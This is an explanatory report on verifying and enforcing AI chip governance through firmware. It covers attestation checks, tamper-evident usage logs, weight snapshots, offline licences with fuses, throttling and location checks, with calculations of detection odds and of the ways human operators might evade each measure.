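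The firmware measurements stay accurate until the chip's next reset, because the hardware prevents changes to loaded firmware until then. But a verifier who receives a report on Monday can't tell whether the operator reset the chip on Tuesday and loaded something else. Swapping firmware between checks is one of the main ways to get around an update.

The obvious remedy is to repeat the check at unpredictable times. If an operator runs the wrong firmware for a fraction *f* of the time, and a verifier makes *n* checks at random moments, the chance that every check misses it is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. With 52 checks a year, an operator who cheats 10% of the time has about a 0.4% chance of escaping detection, while one who cheats for a single week has about a 36% chance.

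Those figures are for one chip. Cheating with a whole cluster is much riskier because the verifier can spread its checks over the week. If it checks each of 12,500 servers once a week, it makes about 74 checks an hour, and an operator who switched all the servers at once would probably fail a check within minutes.

This works only if the operator can't restore the approved firmware after the nonce arrives and before the reply is due. The verifier therefore has to set a deadline shorter than the time needed to reset the chip and reload the firmware. That seems feasible for a cluster with an internet connection, although network faults would cause some false alarms. If a cluster is offline, someone has to carry the nonces in and the replies out. The deadline would then be hours or days, long enough to restore the approved firmware.

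## How could a chip keep a record of its use that others can trust?

Attestation covers only one moment, so a verifier who wants to know what a chip did over three months needs a record the chip made while it was working. Firmware is the natural choice for writing that record, because the operator can alter any software above it. The operator must also be unable to change the entries later or stop the firmware from making them.

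### What chips already count

AI chips contain performance counters, small circuits that count how often a particular event happens. Programmers use them to find out why a program is slow. According to Ansari, the H100's counters track floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses, power, and traffic on the links to other GPUs and to the host computer.

A regulator could use these numbers to check whether a group of chips had done enough computation to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training, or 2.6 × 10²¹ in 30 days, so about 3,900 of them could reach the threshold in that time.

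Programmers use performance counters to time individual functions, so the counters need to be easy to reset and read. An operator could use the same features to hide a training run, or alter the reading in the driver before anyone else sees it. Ansari considers adapted performance counters the cheapest form of metering but the weakest against a determined cheat, and would use them mainly for domestic rules with cooperative cloud companies.

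A better record could contain a total, a list of jobs, or evidence of the computation itself:

| Record | Example of an entry | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Total work done | 2.6 × 10²¹ operations in June | Whether the chip trained a model or answered users' questions |
| Signed log of jobs | Job 212: program hash 5e0b, 64 chips, 31 hours | What data the program used and what it produced |
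| Evidence of the computation | Hash of the model in memory at 03:12 on 9 June | How the model came about, unless the operator supplies more files |

### A total that can only rise

In the scheme O'Gara and colleagues describe, a meter in the chip counts clock cycles or operations, and the chip signs the total with its private key. The total has to survive a loss of power, or the operator could erase it by unplugging the server. Flash memory keeps its contents without power, but it is slow and wears out with frequent rewriting. The chip might therefore save the total once an hour and carry a capacitor with enough energy to save the latest value when the power fails. Without a capacitor, it could round the total up at every start, so that cutting the power never lowers the count. An offline licence could use the same kind of meter.

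Adding up the totals of 10,000 chips gives the work done by the whole cluster. Working out how much computation went into one model is harder, because chips pass results back and forth. Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each chip kept a single running sum, A would add B's figure of 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000 instead of the true total of 3,000, because B's figure already includes A's operations.

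Petrie and Aarne avoid this by having each chip keep a list of counts, one for every chip whose work could have influenced its data. When a chip receives another chip's list, it keeps the higher of the two counts for each entry. Chip A then has 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B, which correctly adds up to 3,000. A list covering a million chips would take about 30 megabytes.

An operator could still train a model up to the legal limit, save it, and load it into a "new" run as if it were ordinary data. To prevent this, Petrie and Aarne propose that the system hash all data from outside and accept it only if an auditor has vouched for it or first saw its hash some months earlier. They calculate that with a limit of 10²⁶ operations and a three-month wait, reaching 10²⁷ in steps would take at least 30 months. In their design, a separate processor does this bookkeeping and handles all the chip's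 incoming and outgoing data. Current chips have no such processor, and firmware on the GPU itself would probably give a weaker guarantee.

### Chained hashes and the log that was never written

A log of jobs soon outgrows the chip's protected memory, so the operator will normally store it. Firmware can make later edits visible by chaining the entries. If *e*ᵢ is entry number *i*, the firmware computes *h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *e*ᵢ), so each hash depends on the one before it:

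| Entry | Content | Hash of this entry and the previous hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 chips, 31 hours | 91fe |
| 2 | 4,000 chips, 600 hours | 3b07 |
| 3 | 8 chips, 2 hours | d5a2 |

If the operator changes 4,000 chips to 40, or deletes entry 2, the hashes from that point on no longer match. Anyone can run the hash function, though, so the operator could recompute them all. To prevent this from going unnoticed, the chip must keep the latest hash, d5a2, in memory that the operator cannot rewrite, or sign it and send it to the verifier. The protected hash also lets the verifier detect the removal of the last entry, because the shortened log would end in 3b07. The chip needs to protect only this one hash, which is 32 bytes with SHA-256, however long the log gets.

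None of this helps if the firmware never logged the job. An operator could restart the chips with older firmware that keeps no log, train a model for a month, and then restore the new firmware. The next entry would follow on from d5a2, so the chain would still be valid.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a design for workload certificates, which are signed statements of how a chip produced a result, for instance that a particular program and dataset produced a particular model. The design needs permanent secure boot, meaning that the chip can never run without the approved firmware. Hardware often has an option to switch secure boot off, so an operator could run a job without certificates and then switch secure boot back on. A firmware update could probably remove the option, but Baker and colleagues note that hardware makers have tried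 this and left exploitable flaws. Secure boot would also have to reject the maker's own older firmware.

The operator might also let the firmware issue a certificate and then fail to hand it over. The simplest remedy is for the chip to keep a count in fuses or other protected memory. If the chip reports 212 certificates and the operator produces 211, one is missing.

The verifier can also compare the certificates with the total computing time available, which can reveal a large job even if the firmware failed to log it. A cluster of 1,000 chips has 720,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the certificates cover 610,000, the operator has to account for the other 110,000. Repairs and idle time might explain some of the gap, and the verifier could check claims of idle time against electricity use.

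Baker and colleagues also consider clusters that mix logging chips with chips that keep no log. They suggest that each chip check that the others are running the required firmware before it works with them.

The certificates must be accurate as well as complete. In this design, the operator declares whether a job trains a model or runs one, and where the model and data are in memory. The firmware or a later test has to check the declaration. A program could disguise a model as harmless data, and Baker and colleagues list detecting such tricks among problems that still need research.

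### Comparing snapshots with a declared training run

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to gather evidence of the computation itself. It relies on a model's weights, the numbers that training gradually adjusts. A large model's weights don't fit on one chip, so each chip holds a part of them, often millions or billions of numbers. The scheme works like this:

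1. At random moments, the firmware briefly pauses the chip and copies the weights in its memory to the operator's storage.
2. The firmware hashes the copy. It keeps the hash in protected memory, or signs it and sends it to a server that the verifier trusts.
3. For every training run, the operator keeps a transcript: the settings, the training data in order, and complete copies of the model saved at intervals, called checkpoints.
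4. An inspector picks a chip and reads its hashes. For each one, the operator must produce the matching weights and the transcript of the run they came from.
5. The verifier repeats a few short stretches of the training. Starting from one checkpoint and using the declared data, it should arrive close to the next.

Step 5 tests whether ‖*W* − *W*′‖ < ε, where *W* is the checkpoint the operator declared, *W*′ is the one the verifier obtained, and ε is a small tolerance. The tolerance is needed because tiny differences in the hardware's arithmetic accumulate over many steps, so the two checkpoints would rarely be identical.

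The snapshots have to be taken at random times because an operator who knew the schedule could load a harmless model just before each one. Weights make good evidence because two different training runs are extremely unlikely to produce the same millions of numbers. If the operator trained a forbidden model, the inspector would have a hash that no honest transcript of a permitted run would match.

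It is still unclear whether a dishonest transcript could explain a weight snapshot. Shavit built on an earlier technique called proof of learning, which other researchers had already fooled. A government hiding a weapons project might also be willing to spend more on faking the transcript than it spent on the original training. As a defence, Shavit suggests that the firmware log a hash of the settings and data before training starts, when nobody can know what the weights will be at the next snapshot. This doesn't work well for reinforcement learning, because the model generates much of its training data during training. Developers rely on that method far more now than they did in 2023.

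A company could also cheat by declaring one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last one ended. Shavit would require every run to start from random weights that the verifier can reproduce from a declared number. But companies often have good reasons to continue training an existing model, so a practical rule would have to let them link the new transcript to the old one.

The firmware also has to find the weights, which different programs store in different parts of memory. Some customers use AI chips for other work, such as climate modelling, which has no weights to save. Shavit accepted that some chips would have to be exempt until firmware could reliably tell these uses apart.

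### How many chips would inspectors need to check?

Inspectors can check a random sample of chips rather than all of them. If a fraction *f* of the chips took part in a hidden run and inspectors check *n* chips, the chance of finding at least one that took part is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ, the same formula as for random attestation checks. With *f* = 1% and *n* = 300, the chance is about 95%. Reaching the same chance would take 29 inspections if 10% of the chips took part, and 2,995 if only 0.1% did.

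The size of the operator's stock affects the formula's result only through *f*. A hidden run on 1,000 chips uses 1% of a stock of 100,000 chips but only 0.1% of a stock of a million.

In Shavit's scheme, a chip used in a run provides evidence only if its firmware saved a snapshot during that run. If the firmware saves a snapshot every ten days on average, the chance of at least one in 30 days is 1 − e⁻³, or 95%. This reduces the chance of detection in the first example from 95.1% to 94.3%.

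Shavit calculated how many inspections would give a 90% chance of catching a run of about 10²⁵ operations within 30 days. An operator with 100,000 H100s would need 771 a year, or about 63 a month. A world stock of 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, would need about 232,000 a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The number of inspections grows in proportion to the world's computing power. Epoch AI's smuggling estimates imply that the world had the equivalent of about 22 million H100s at the end of 2025, so it could soon reach the 30 million in Shavit's example.

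These figures assume that inspectors choose from a complete list of chips. Chips missing from the list can never be selected. An operator might also install the logging firmware just before a visit and present an innocent-looking, nearly empty log. To prevent this, Shavit proposes that each chip attest well before an inspection that it is running the right firmware. Inspectors would also look for physical tampering with the logging mechanism.

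### Chips that report violations

Firmware could also detect a forbidden use, such as connecting too many chips together, and automatically notify the verifier. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) calls this "chip-based reporting", whether it happens on the chip or on a closely associated part, such as a network card. The closest precedent it gives is Nvidia's restriction on cryptocurrency mining.

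Reporting only violations would spare inspectors a lot of reading and reveal little about lawful work. But if no alarm arrives, the chip may be obeying the rules, cut off from the network, or running altered firmware. A verifier could reduce this uncertainty by requiring a signed "no violation" message every week, with a fresh nonce. Wasil and colleagues also warn that an operator might divide training among separate sites so that no single chip detects a violation.

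### Storage and privacy

The hashes take up hardly any space. One snapshot every ten days for five years produces 183 hashes per chip, which is less than 6 kilobytes. The copies of the weights take up far more. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would make about 10,000 snapshots a day, and if each one filled the chip's 80 gigabytes of memory, the operator would have to save 800 terabytes a day and keep it all until the next inspection. A verifier would also need a rule for lost copies, because a disk failure can look the same as the deliberate destruction of evidence.

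A log of every small program sent to the GPUs would also be large. Petrie and Aarne estimate about 10 kilobytes a second for each chip, which comes to 86 terabytes a day for the same cluster.

Even a simple total can reveal something to competitors, since a sudden rise may mean that a company has started training a new model. A cloud company's job log would show when each customer works and on how many chips. The snapshots are the most sensitive because they contain pieces of the model, which a thief could use or sell. Hashes hide the weights from someone who doesn't have them. But anyone who already has a copy of the model, such as one published on the internet, could hash the same piece and find out that the chip had used that model. Adding a secret random number to the data before hashing would prevent this.

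O'Gara and colleagues worry that leaks could also make AI development less safe. Developers might copy a rival's breakthrough, or rush their own work because they expected someone to copy it. Governments and armed forces would have even stronger reasons to object to logging on their chips.

Shavit proposes doing the detailed checking on a small cluster that the operator and verifier both trust, with no outside connection. The operator brings the transcript there, and the verifier learns only whether it passed. Petrie and Aarne suggest keeping logs sealed like an aircraft's flight recorder and opening them only after an incident, or giving regulators access after a delay. A sealed log protects secrets well, but it wouldn't help a regulator stop a dangerous training run before it finished.

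Cloud computing complicates all of these arrangements because the model often belongs to a customer. If the customer uses confidential computing, the cloud company can't read the model and so can't explain a snapshot of it. The firmware would have to encrypt each snapshot with the customer's key, and the customer would have to answer the inspector's questions.

### What exists so far

Developers have built parts of such a system. Baker and colleagues cite a limited 2023 open-source version of workload certificates. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne reported that two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, were working on signed records of how a model was trained. In EQTY's approach, keys in the CPU and GPU sign a record of the software loaded at the start, and a temporary key then signs the code and data loaded during training. The resulting record is good evidence about a job the operator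 chooses to declare, but the operator can run other jobs without the recording software.

Petrie and Aarne also mention a working prototype that uses a separate device to measure a chip's power use in fine detail. The device doesn't depend on the chip's firmware, so its measurements could be used to check a log that the firmware keeps. In April 2026, Ansari still cited an assessment that found no functional prototypes for metering on the chip itself.

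## How would an offline licence switch a chip on and off?

An offline licence gives one chip a fixed allowance of work. The chip's usage meter counts the allowance down, and the chip stops when it reaches zero, until the operator supplies another licence. A regulator only has to stop issuing licences for a chip to switch it off.

An "off" command would be much less reliable than a licence that expires. An operator who is hiding a cluster can disconnect it from the internet and shield it from radio signals, so the command would never reach the chips that the regulator most wanted to stop. With an expiring licence, the operator has to request a new one to keep the chips running. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a proposal for an international "pause button" for AI development, notes that this works even on clusters with no network connection.

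### The licence and the four checks

In Petrie's 2024 design, a licence is a small file with four parts:

- the identity number of the chip
- the licence's own number
- the number of clock cycles it allows
- the regulator's digital signature on the other three parts

A clock cycle is one tick of the internal clock that times a chip's circuits. Petrie's design counts cycles because every AI chip can already do this and because they correspond closely to time in use, which allows simple rules. The count can't be used to tell one kind of work from another, but the design only has to turn a chip on or off.

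After secure boot, the firmware does the following:

1. It looks for a licence in the chip's storage.
2. It checks that the licence names this chip, that its number is higher than that of any licence already used, that the allowance is reasonable, and that the signature matches the regulator's public key.
3. If any check fails, the chip reports that it has no valid licence and refuses to compute.
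4. If all four succeed, the firmware records the licence number in protected memory. It then adds the allowance to the meter, and the operator can use the chip normally.
5. The meter goes down as the clock ticks. At zero the chip halts, and the firmware returns to step 1.

The order in step 4 matters because if the firmware added the allowance first, a power cut at the wrong moment would leave a used licence looking unused.

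The regulator's public key is part of the firmware file, so the maker's signature protects it from changes. The check on the allowance catches mistakes that the signature check can't. Without it, if a clerk typed three extra zeros, a one-week licence would last more than 18 years and its signature would still be valid.

Suppose chip 4471 has used licences 1 to 11, and its operator tries four more files:

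| Chip | Licence number | Cycles | Signature | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4471 | 12 | 10¹⁵ | Valid | Accepted |
| 4471 | 11 | 10¹⁵ | Valid | Rejected: already used |
| 4472 | 12 | 10¹⁵ | Valid | Rejected: wrong chip |
| 4471 | 12 | 10¹⁷ | Invalid, because the operator edited the cycles | Rejected |

To get licences, the owner sends the regulator a list of chip numbers, in the simplest case by email. The regulator might also ask who owns the chips, where they are and what they are for. Petrie suggests that the regulator sign the licences and the chip maker distribute them from its existing servers. For an offline cluster, someone would carry the files in. At around 200 bytes each, licences for 100,000 chips would take up about 20 megabytes.

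### How long should each licence last?

The example licence in Petrie's paper allows 10¹⁵ cycles. At 1.7 GHz, a plausible speed for a data-centre GPU, the licence would last 10¹⁵ ÷ (1.7 × 10⁹) ≈ 588,000 seconds, or 6.8 days. At 1.2 GHz it would last 9.6 days, though the chip would do less work each day. The licence has no expiry date, so the chip doesn't need to track the date.

A regulator who wants to be able to stop chips quickly would prefer short licences. But the chip has to remember which licences it has used, in memory that the operator can't rewrite. Petrie suggests using spare fuses, the same kind of one-way memory that can hold the minimum-version counter for firmware. If the chip blows one fuse for each licence, the count of blown fuses gives the number of the last licence used. But Petrie could only guess that a chip might have tens, or perhaps hundreds, of spare fuse bits.

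If a chip has 100 spare fuse bits and a working life of five years, each licence has to last about 18 days (1,826 days ÷ 100). If the regulator issued 6.8-day licences instead, the chip would run out of fuses in less than two years and could accept no more licences.

The table shows the effect of having more or fewer fuses. It assumes that chips run continuously for five years, that operators hold no spare licences, and that licences expire at evenly spread times.

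| Spare fuse bits | Length of each licence | Average time until a chip halts | Longest time | Licences a day for 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 61 days | 30 days | 61 days | 1,600 |
| 100 | 18 days | 9 days | 18 days | 5,500 |
| 300 | 6 days | 3 days | 6 days | 16,400 |

Even in the bottom row, shutdown isn't fast. If a developer discovered on a Monday that a model was dangerous, half the chips would still be running on Thursday. That delay may be acceptable for export controls, which aim to make smuggled chips worthless over months and years, but it would be poor protection against a model that was already causing harm.

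The number of licences looks like a smaller problem because software can request and install most of them. Petrie also points out that large companies own most AI chips and can handle the reporting.

Restarts use up fuses too, because in the basic design a chip that loses power also loses whatever remains of its allowance. Every start therefore needs a new licence, and every new licence uses a fuse. A chip with 100 spare fuses could start only 100 times after the update, however large its licences were. An operator who restarted the servers every two weeks would need 130 fuses per chip over five years. To keep its remaining allowance when the power goes off, the chip would need protected memory that it could rewrite as the allowance was used. Ordinary flash memory wouldn't work, because the operator could restore an earlier, higher balance.

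### Ways to cheat and what stops them

If a chip accepted the same licence repeatedly, one licence would last for ever. The rule that each licence number must be higher than the last prevents this, provided the operator cannot tamper with the chip's record of the last number. A signature on the record would stop the operator from inventing a new one, but the operator could still restore an old, correctly signed copy from before the chip used the licence. Petrie prefers fuses because of this attack, known as a replay. The rule also means that an operator who installs licence 9 before licence 8 can never use licence 8.

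The chip number in the licence stops an operator from sharing one licence file among thousands of chips. This works only if each chip has a number that nobody can change. For a chip without one, Petrie suggests that the firmware generate a random number and store it in protected memory. The owner must be able to read the number to apply for licences.

An operator might stockpile licences to keep working after the regulator stops issuing them. The licences carry no date, so a saved one stays valid for years. Petrie proposes issuing new licences only after attestation shows that the chip has used the earlier ones. If the regulator allows each chip one spare, the longest wait in the middle row of the table rises from 18 days to 37. With five spares it would be 110 days, enough to finish a long training run.

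**Avoiding the meter.** An operator could try to make the meter count too slowly, use the chip in a way that skips the check against the allowance, or disable the halt. To counter false readings, Petrie would compare several clocks and discard the remaining allowance if they disagreed. Clocks never agree perfectly, so the firmware would need some tolerance, or a healthy chip could lose two weeks' allowance to a false alarm. To prevent an operator from skipping the check, Petrie would tie it to an operation the chip must perform often and can't easily do without. Petrie offers little on protecting the halt, because that depends on how the maker builds it. The halt's protection is probably the least certain part of the design.

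**False applications.** The firmware can't tell whether the regulator should have approved a licence. The smugglers in CNAS's Malaysian case, for instance, could have kept applying for licences through their shell company. Petrie relies on unannounced inspections to find missing chips. Licences would still force smugglers to keep up the deception for as long as they wanted to use the chips, instead of fooling inspectors once or twice.

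Forging a licence would require the regulator's private key. Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, so that a thief would need more than one key.

The cheating discussed so far involves little or no tampering with the hardware. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* rates the tamper resistance of offline licensing as low when firmware enforces it, and says well-resourced attackers might get around it. Licensing circuits built into the chip would be stronger but take years longer.

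### Chips without protected memory

For chips with no spare protected memory, Petrie proposes a different exchange. At each start, the chip generates a request containing a nonce. The operator sends the request to the regulator, which signs and returns it, automatically if the regulator has already approved the chip. The chip then works for a set number of operations before it needs a new signature.

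Old replies don't work, so the chip needs no record of past licences and the operator can't stockpile replies. The number of fuses also no longer limits how many licences a chip can receive, so each licence could last as little as a day, or an hour.

In exchange, the operator depends heavily on the regulator. Every restart has to wait for an answer to a request, whereas stored licences let a data centre restart its servers without contacting anyone. The answer might take a second for a cluster with an internet connection, but at an offline site someone would have to carry thousands of requests out and the replies back in. If the regulator's server failed for a day, every chip whose permission ran out that day would stop. The server would also be an obvious target for anyone who wanted to disrupt a country's AI industry.

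For a well-connected cloud company the request system seems better, even on chips that do have spare fuses. Stored licences suit offline sites.

### Stopping completely or falling to 1%

The January 2024 RAND paper by Kulp and colleagues also proposed offline licensing. Ansari reports that in RAND's version, a GPU drops to 1% of its computing performance when its licence expires, instead of halting.

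For training large models, slowing an unlicensed chip to 1% of its speed is almost as effective as halting it. At 1%, reaching the EU's threshold in 30 days would take about 390,000 H100s instead of 3,900, and a smuggler with 2,400 unlicensed chips would have the equivalent of 24. An honest operator whose licence had expired could still test the slowed chip, copy data off it and install a new licence without special recovery software. But 1% of an H100 is enough to run a small model slowly, so a regulator who wanted to prevent all AI use would prefer a halt.

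O'Gara and colleagues describe RAND's scheme as three separate parts: a licence, a meter, and a "throttling action" that takes effect when there is no licence. A designer can change one part and keep the others. For example, the meter could count energy or data moved to memory instead of clock cycles, and the throttling could affect everything or only one function, such as memory transfers.

Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, object to complete shutdown because it disrupts every other job on the system and creates a single point of failure. They propose circuits that slow a chip by degrees, for instance by restricting its cache, the small, fast memory next to the processing units. In simulations of an A100, cutting one measure of cache capacity to an eighth made the chip up to 80% slower at processing a user's prompt.

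Those circuits would have to be built into new chips. A firmware update could more easily lower the clock speed, which firmware already controls. In the same simulations, running the chip's internal network at an eighth of its normal clock speed cut prompt processing by 87%. That is far from RAND's 99%, and a real chip may not run reliably at a hundredth of its usual speed. The firmware might instead let the chip work for a fraction of each second and keep it idle for the rest.

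### Intel On Demand

Chip companies have already sold products that work similarly. In January 2023 Intel launched On Demand, which let customers pay to activate features of its new Xeon server processors after purchase. HPCwire's *Intel's Rental Service on Chips Could Face Buyer Backlash* (2023) compared it to renting a film. The features were mostly accelerators, circuits that speed up particular jobs such as moving data. Every eligible processor contained them, but they did nothing until the customer installed an activation file.

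Intel's technical documentation (2022) describes a file much like Petrie's. It contains a number identifying one processor, a unique licence number and a list of features to activate, and the processor authenticates it before accepting it. One type of licence activates a feature permanently, and another allows metered use. The processor counts the time for each metered feature, normally in seconds, and keeps a master counter of its time powered on, which can only go up. It can also attest to its licence and meter records by supplying signed hashes of both.

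Intel, too, had to ration protected memory. The processor limits how many activation files a customer can install between restarts, and it warns when its licence memory has used 50%, 75% and 90% of the updates it can take. Unlike Petrie's fuses, this memory can be rewritten many times, which a running meter needs. Another difference is that Intel's documentation allows for moving a licence from one processor to another.

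Intel appears to have discontinued On Demand. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative*, Intel archived the project's public code repository in November 2025 and removed most of the documents from its website. HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* adds that the feature is missing from Intel's later Xeon 6 processors. In April 2026, Ansari still repeated RAND's description of it as commercially viable.

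Customers reportedly objected on commercial grounds, because they felt that Intel was charging them twice for circuits they already owned. Tom's Hardware doubts that the product ever sold well. Intel had met the same reaction in the early 2010s, when it sold codes that unlocked extra memory and processing features on a cheap Pentium. TechRadar's *Widely panned is an understatement* reports that the response was hostile and that Intel soon withdrew the codes.

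On Demand is good evidence that a large chip maker can put signed licences and meters into ordinary server processors. It is weaker evidence that they can resist a determined attacker, because a customer who defeated them would only have saved a fee. On Demand's failure suggests that chip makers won't adopt licensing to please their customers. Petrie's licences would restrict customers more, since an AI chip without one would do nothing, whereas an unlicensed Intel processor still did all its normal work. Makers would probably adopt them only if the law required it or if they got something in return, such as the access to restricted markets that Petrie suggested.

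### Nvidia's licences for virtual GPUs

Nvidia already licenses some uses of its data-centre GPUs. Its virtual GPU software lets several virtual machines share one physical GPU, and each machine needs a licence. According to Nvidia's documentation, an unlicensed machine starts at full capability but loses it in stages. After 20 minutes, the software limits graphics to 15 frames a second and slows programs that use CUDA, Nvidia's system for running general calculations on a GPU. After 24 hours, the limit drops to 3 frames a second and CUDA stops working. These restrictions were still in force in March 2026, when Nvidia's *Luxmark causes a segmentation fault on an unlicensed Linux client* (2026) explained that a program had crashed because CUDA was disabled on an unlicensed machine.

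A machine normally borrows its licence over a network from a shared pool and returns it afterwards. For offline machines, Nvidia offers a licence file that the customer installs locally and can use on only one machine. Customers can also run their own licence server. Starting with version 3.4 of the server software, the Nvidia files that supply such a server expire three years after download.

This system protects Nvidia's revenue against ordinary customers, so its defences are light. Nvidia says it enforces licences "through software", which an operator can alter more easily than signed firmware. The system also relies on the computer's own clock, and Nvidia's *Troubleshooting* warns that licensing may fail if the clock's date is wrong or someone has set it too far back. Petrie's licences avoid that weakness by counting cycles.

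Nvidia's software allows 20 minutes of full performance without a licence, counted from start-up. Copying this rule in a governance licence would be a mistake, because users could get another 20 minutes by restarting the AI chip.

### When licences arrive late

A chip can't distinguish a late licence from a refused one, so it would halt in either case. A licence might be late because the regulator's server broke, a form went unprocessed or a courier missed a flight to an offline site.

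Large training runs are especially vulnerable to late renewals because the chips work in step, so if one stops, the others soon have to wait for its results. Suppose a run uses 10,000 chips and each renewal has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being late, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is late is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. With 18-day licences, renewed 20 times a year, the run would stop about 13 times a year. Each time, the company would have to replace the chip or wait for the licence, then restart from its last checkpoint. If it saved a checkpoint every hour, it would lose half an hour's work on average, or 5,000 chip-hours. If a whole batch of licences were a day late, the loss would be 240,000 chip-hours.

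A power failure would be worse because every chip would lose its remaining allowance at once. A company with 100,000 chips would need 100,000 new licences before it could resume work. If it held a spare licence for each chip, it could restart immediately, but a second failure before the replacements arrived would leave it with no licences.

Nvidia's customers have had a mild version of this problem. When someone forces a virtual machine off without shutting it down properly, its licence can stay checked out for seven days. Nvidia warns that a company whose machines often stop this way can run out of licences even though it has paid for enough. Nvidia's remedy is a shorter borrowing period, which returns abandoned licences to the pool sooner.

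Spare licences are the simplest protection, which is why Petrie wanted chips to be able to store several. But an 18-day spare meant to give an operator time to sort out a delay would also let a dishonest operator keep computing for 18 more days. A regulator might compromise by issuing emergency licences worth two days each, to cover a weekend or a failed server. Each one would still use a fuse, so a chip with 100 spare bits could not use many of them.

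## Which features could an update restrict, and can a chip tell one workload from another?

An update could also restrict some of a chip's functions while leaving it running. The main proposals would limit which chips may connect, separate training from running a finished model (inference), cap the total number of operations, or stop a chip outside an approved region. Limits that apply to all workloads are easier to enforce than limits on training alone, because the firmware would have to detect training even when the operator disguises it.

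In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose using firmware updates to add network, mode and regional limits to chips such as the H100. They expect these limits to reduce the number of working smuggled chips, but not to replace export controls. If the H100 can support Petrie's licence, it can probably keep these limits in place too. It is less clear whether the firmware can control the functions it would need to restrict.

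### Which chips may connect, and how fast

Training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. In a January 2024 RAND paper, Kulp and colleagues therefore proposed a "fixed set", in which each chip can communicate quickly only with a small group of others. A buyer could run models on one set but couldn't join many sets into a training cluster.

Chips could be limited to exchanging data within a fixed set. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) use a set of 128 chips as an example, and they expect that building the limit into the chips would require new hardware and take three to five years. In a firmware version, each chip would hold a list of approved partners and refuse links to any others. It would also have to verify each partner's identity. O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting the links for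 this purpose, but Nvidia's Hopper chips can't do that. Chips in different servers also exchange data through network adapters, which run their own firmware, so the GPU's firmware would have to restrict all traffic leaving the chip.

Scher and Thiergart calculated how strict a bandwidth limit would have to be, using Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion weights. During training, each group of 128 chips worked on different data and then shared a correction for every weight. At 2 bytes per correction, a group sends about 810 gigabytes every 6.2 seconds, or 131 gigabytes a second. A group that only runs the model needs at most about 85 kilobytes a second to receive and send text. Training therefore needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth.

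Newer training methods shrink that gap by letting groups train for longer between exchanges and compress what they send. Scher and Thiergart estimated from experiments published in 2023 and 2024 that each method could cut the traffic about a hundredfold, so that training would need only 13 megabytes a second. They proposed a limit of 125 kilobytes a second, which would still make training about 100 times slower. This estimate is rough because the experiments used much smaller models and the compression result came from adjusting an existing model.

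Another hundredfold saving would defeat the proposed limit. A regulator could lower the limit in response, but only slightly before it slowed ordinary inference. Compressing the text would allow a somewhat lower limit. In March 2026, the *Summary* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and Thiergart did this work, still listed progress in training over slow links among the main obstacles to verification.

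The limit would also inconvenience honest operators, since loading the Llama model would take 75 days. Scher and Thiergart suggest allowing a fast connection occasionally, perhaps every 48 hours. They would enforce the limit with network equipment, cameras and inspections, which they consider feasible within one to two years. Firmware would mainly be useful where inspectors can't go.

### A ceiling on operations

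According to Ansari, RAND suggested adding logic that compares the H100's own count of its operations with a maximum set by a licence. This check would be as easy to cheat as a usage meter built on the same counters.

A ceiling on each chip's total operations is also a poor way to separate a forbidden training run from years of ordinary use. Suppose a regulator wants to stop 10,000 H100s from jointly reaching the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. It would have to limit each chip to 10²¹ operations, which an H100 can perform in less than 12 days at full speed. A chip used only to answer users' questions would reach the limit after the same number of operations. The regulator could keep raising the ceiling for approved users, but that would amount to an offline licence. Otherwise, the firmware would have to count training operations separately.

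### Shutdown outside a region

Several servers in known places can check a chip's location by sending it nonces and timing its signed replies. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 5 milliseconds of the request came from no more than 500 kilometres away. Hendrycks and colleagues expect an accuracy of tens to hundreds of kilometres, which is enough to identify most countries, but not to tell which side of a nearby border a chip is on.

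The firmware would need a private key, a quick way to sign replies and a way to halt the chip. The H100 already uses such a key for attestation. Scher and Thiergart think the method may work without new hardware, but they doubt that current chips can protect the key from a physical attack. Someone who extracted the key could use it to sign replies from an approved country. Satellite positioning would be worse, because chips would need antennas and the signals are easy to fake.

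An offline chip can't respond to a delay-based location check. The firmware would have to halt any chip that went too long without confirming its location, so honest operators of offline clusters would need another way to prove where their chips were. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* still considers these checks one of the quicker options for regulators. It warns that other limits may take years of research to secure, and suggests giving chipmakers a staged deadline.

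### Permitted and forbidden functions

Scher and Thiergart give, as one example, a rule against training across more than 16 GPUs. A chipmaker could write the rule as a list of forbidden functions or a list of permitted ones.

With a forbidden list, the chip would run everything except training on 17 or more GPUs. Most users would never notice the rule, but the firmware would have to recognise every form of training, including methods invented after the maker wrote the list. One idea is to block backpropagation, which calculates how each weight should change. Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of this as low, estimate that it would take 2 to 15 years to develop, and say it may be impossible. Backpropagation uses much the same mathematics as other workloads, so a ban would probably require replacing the software that AI developers use and stopping them from writing code outside it.

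With a permitted list, the chip runs only approved code. Scher and Thiergart imagine an international authority approving, for example, the use of one 70-billion-weight Llama model on an eight-GPU server and issuing the code for it. The firmware then only has to check a signature or compare a hash. They rate this as medium, at two to five years. The burden falls instead on legitimate users, who need approval for every new program and bug fix. A company that serves one model for months might cope, but a university group that rewrites its code several times a day could hardly work.

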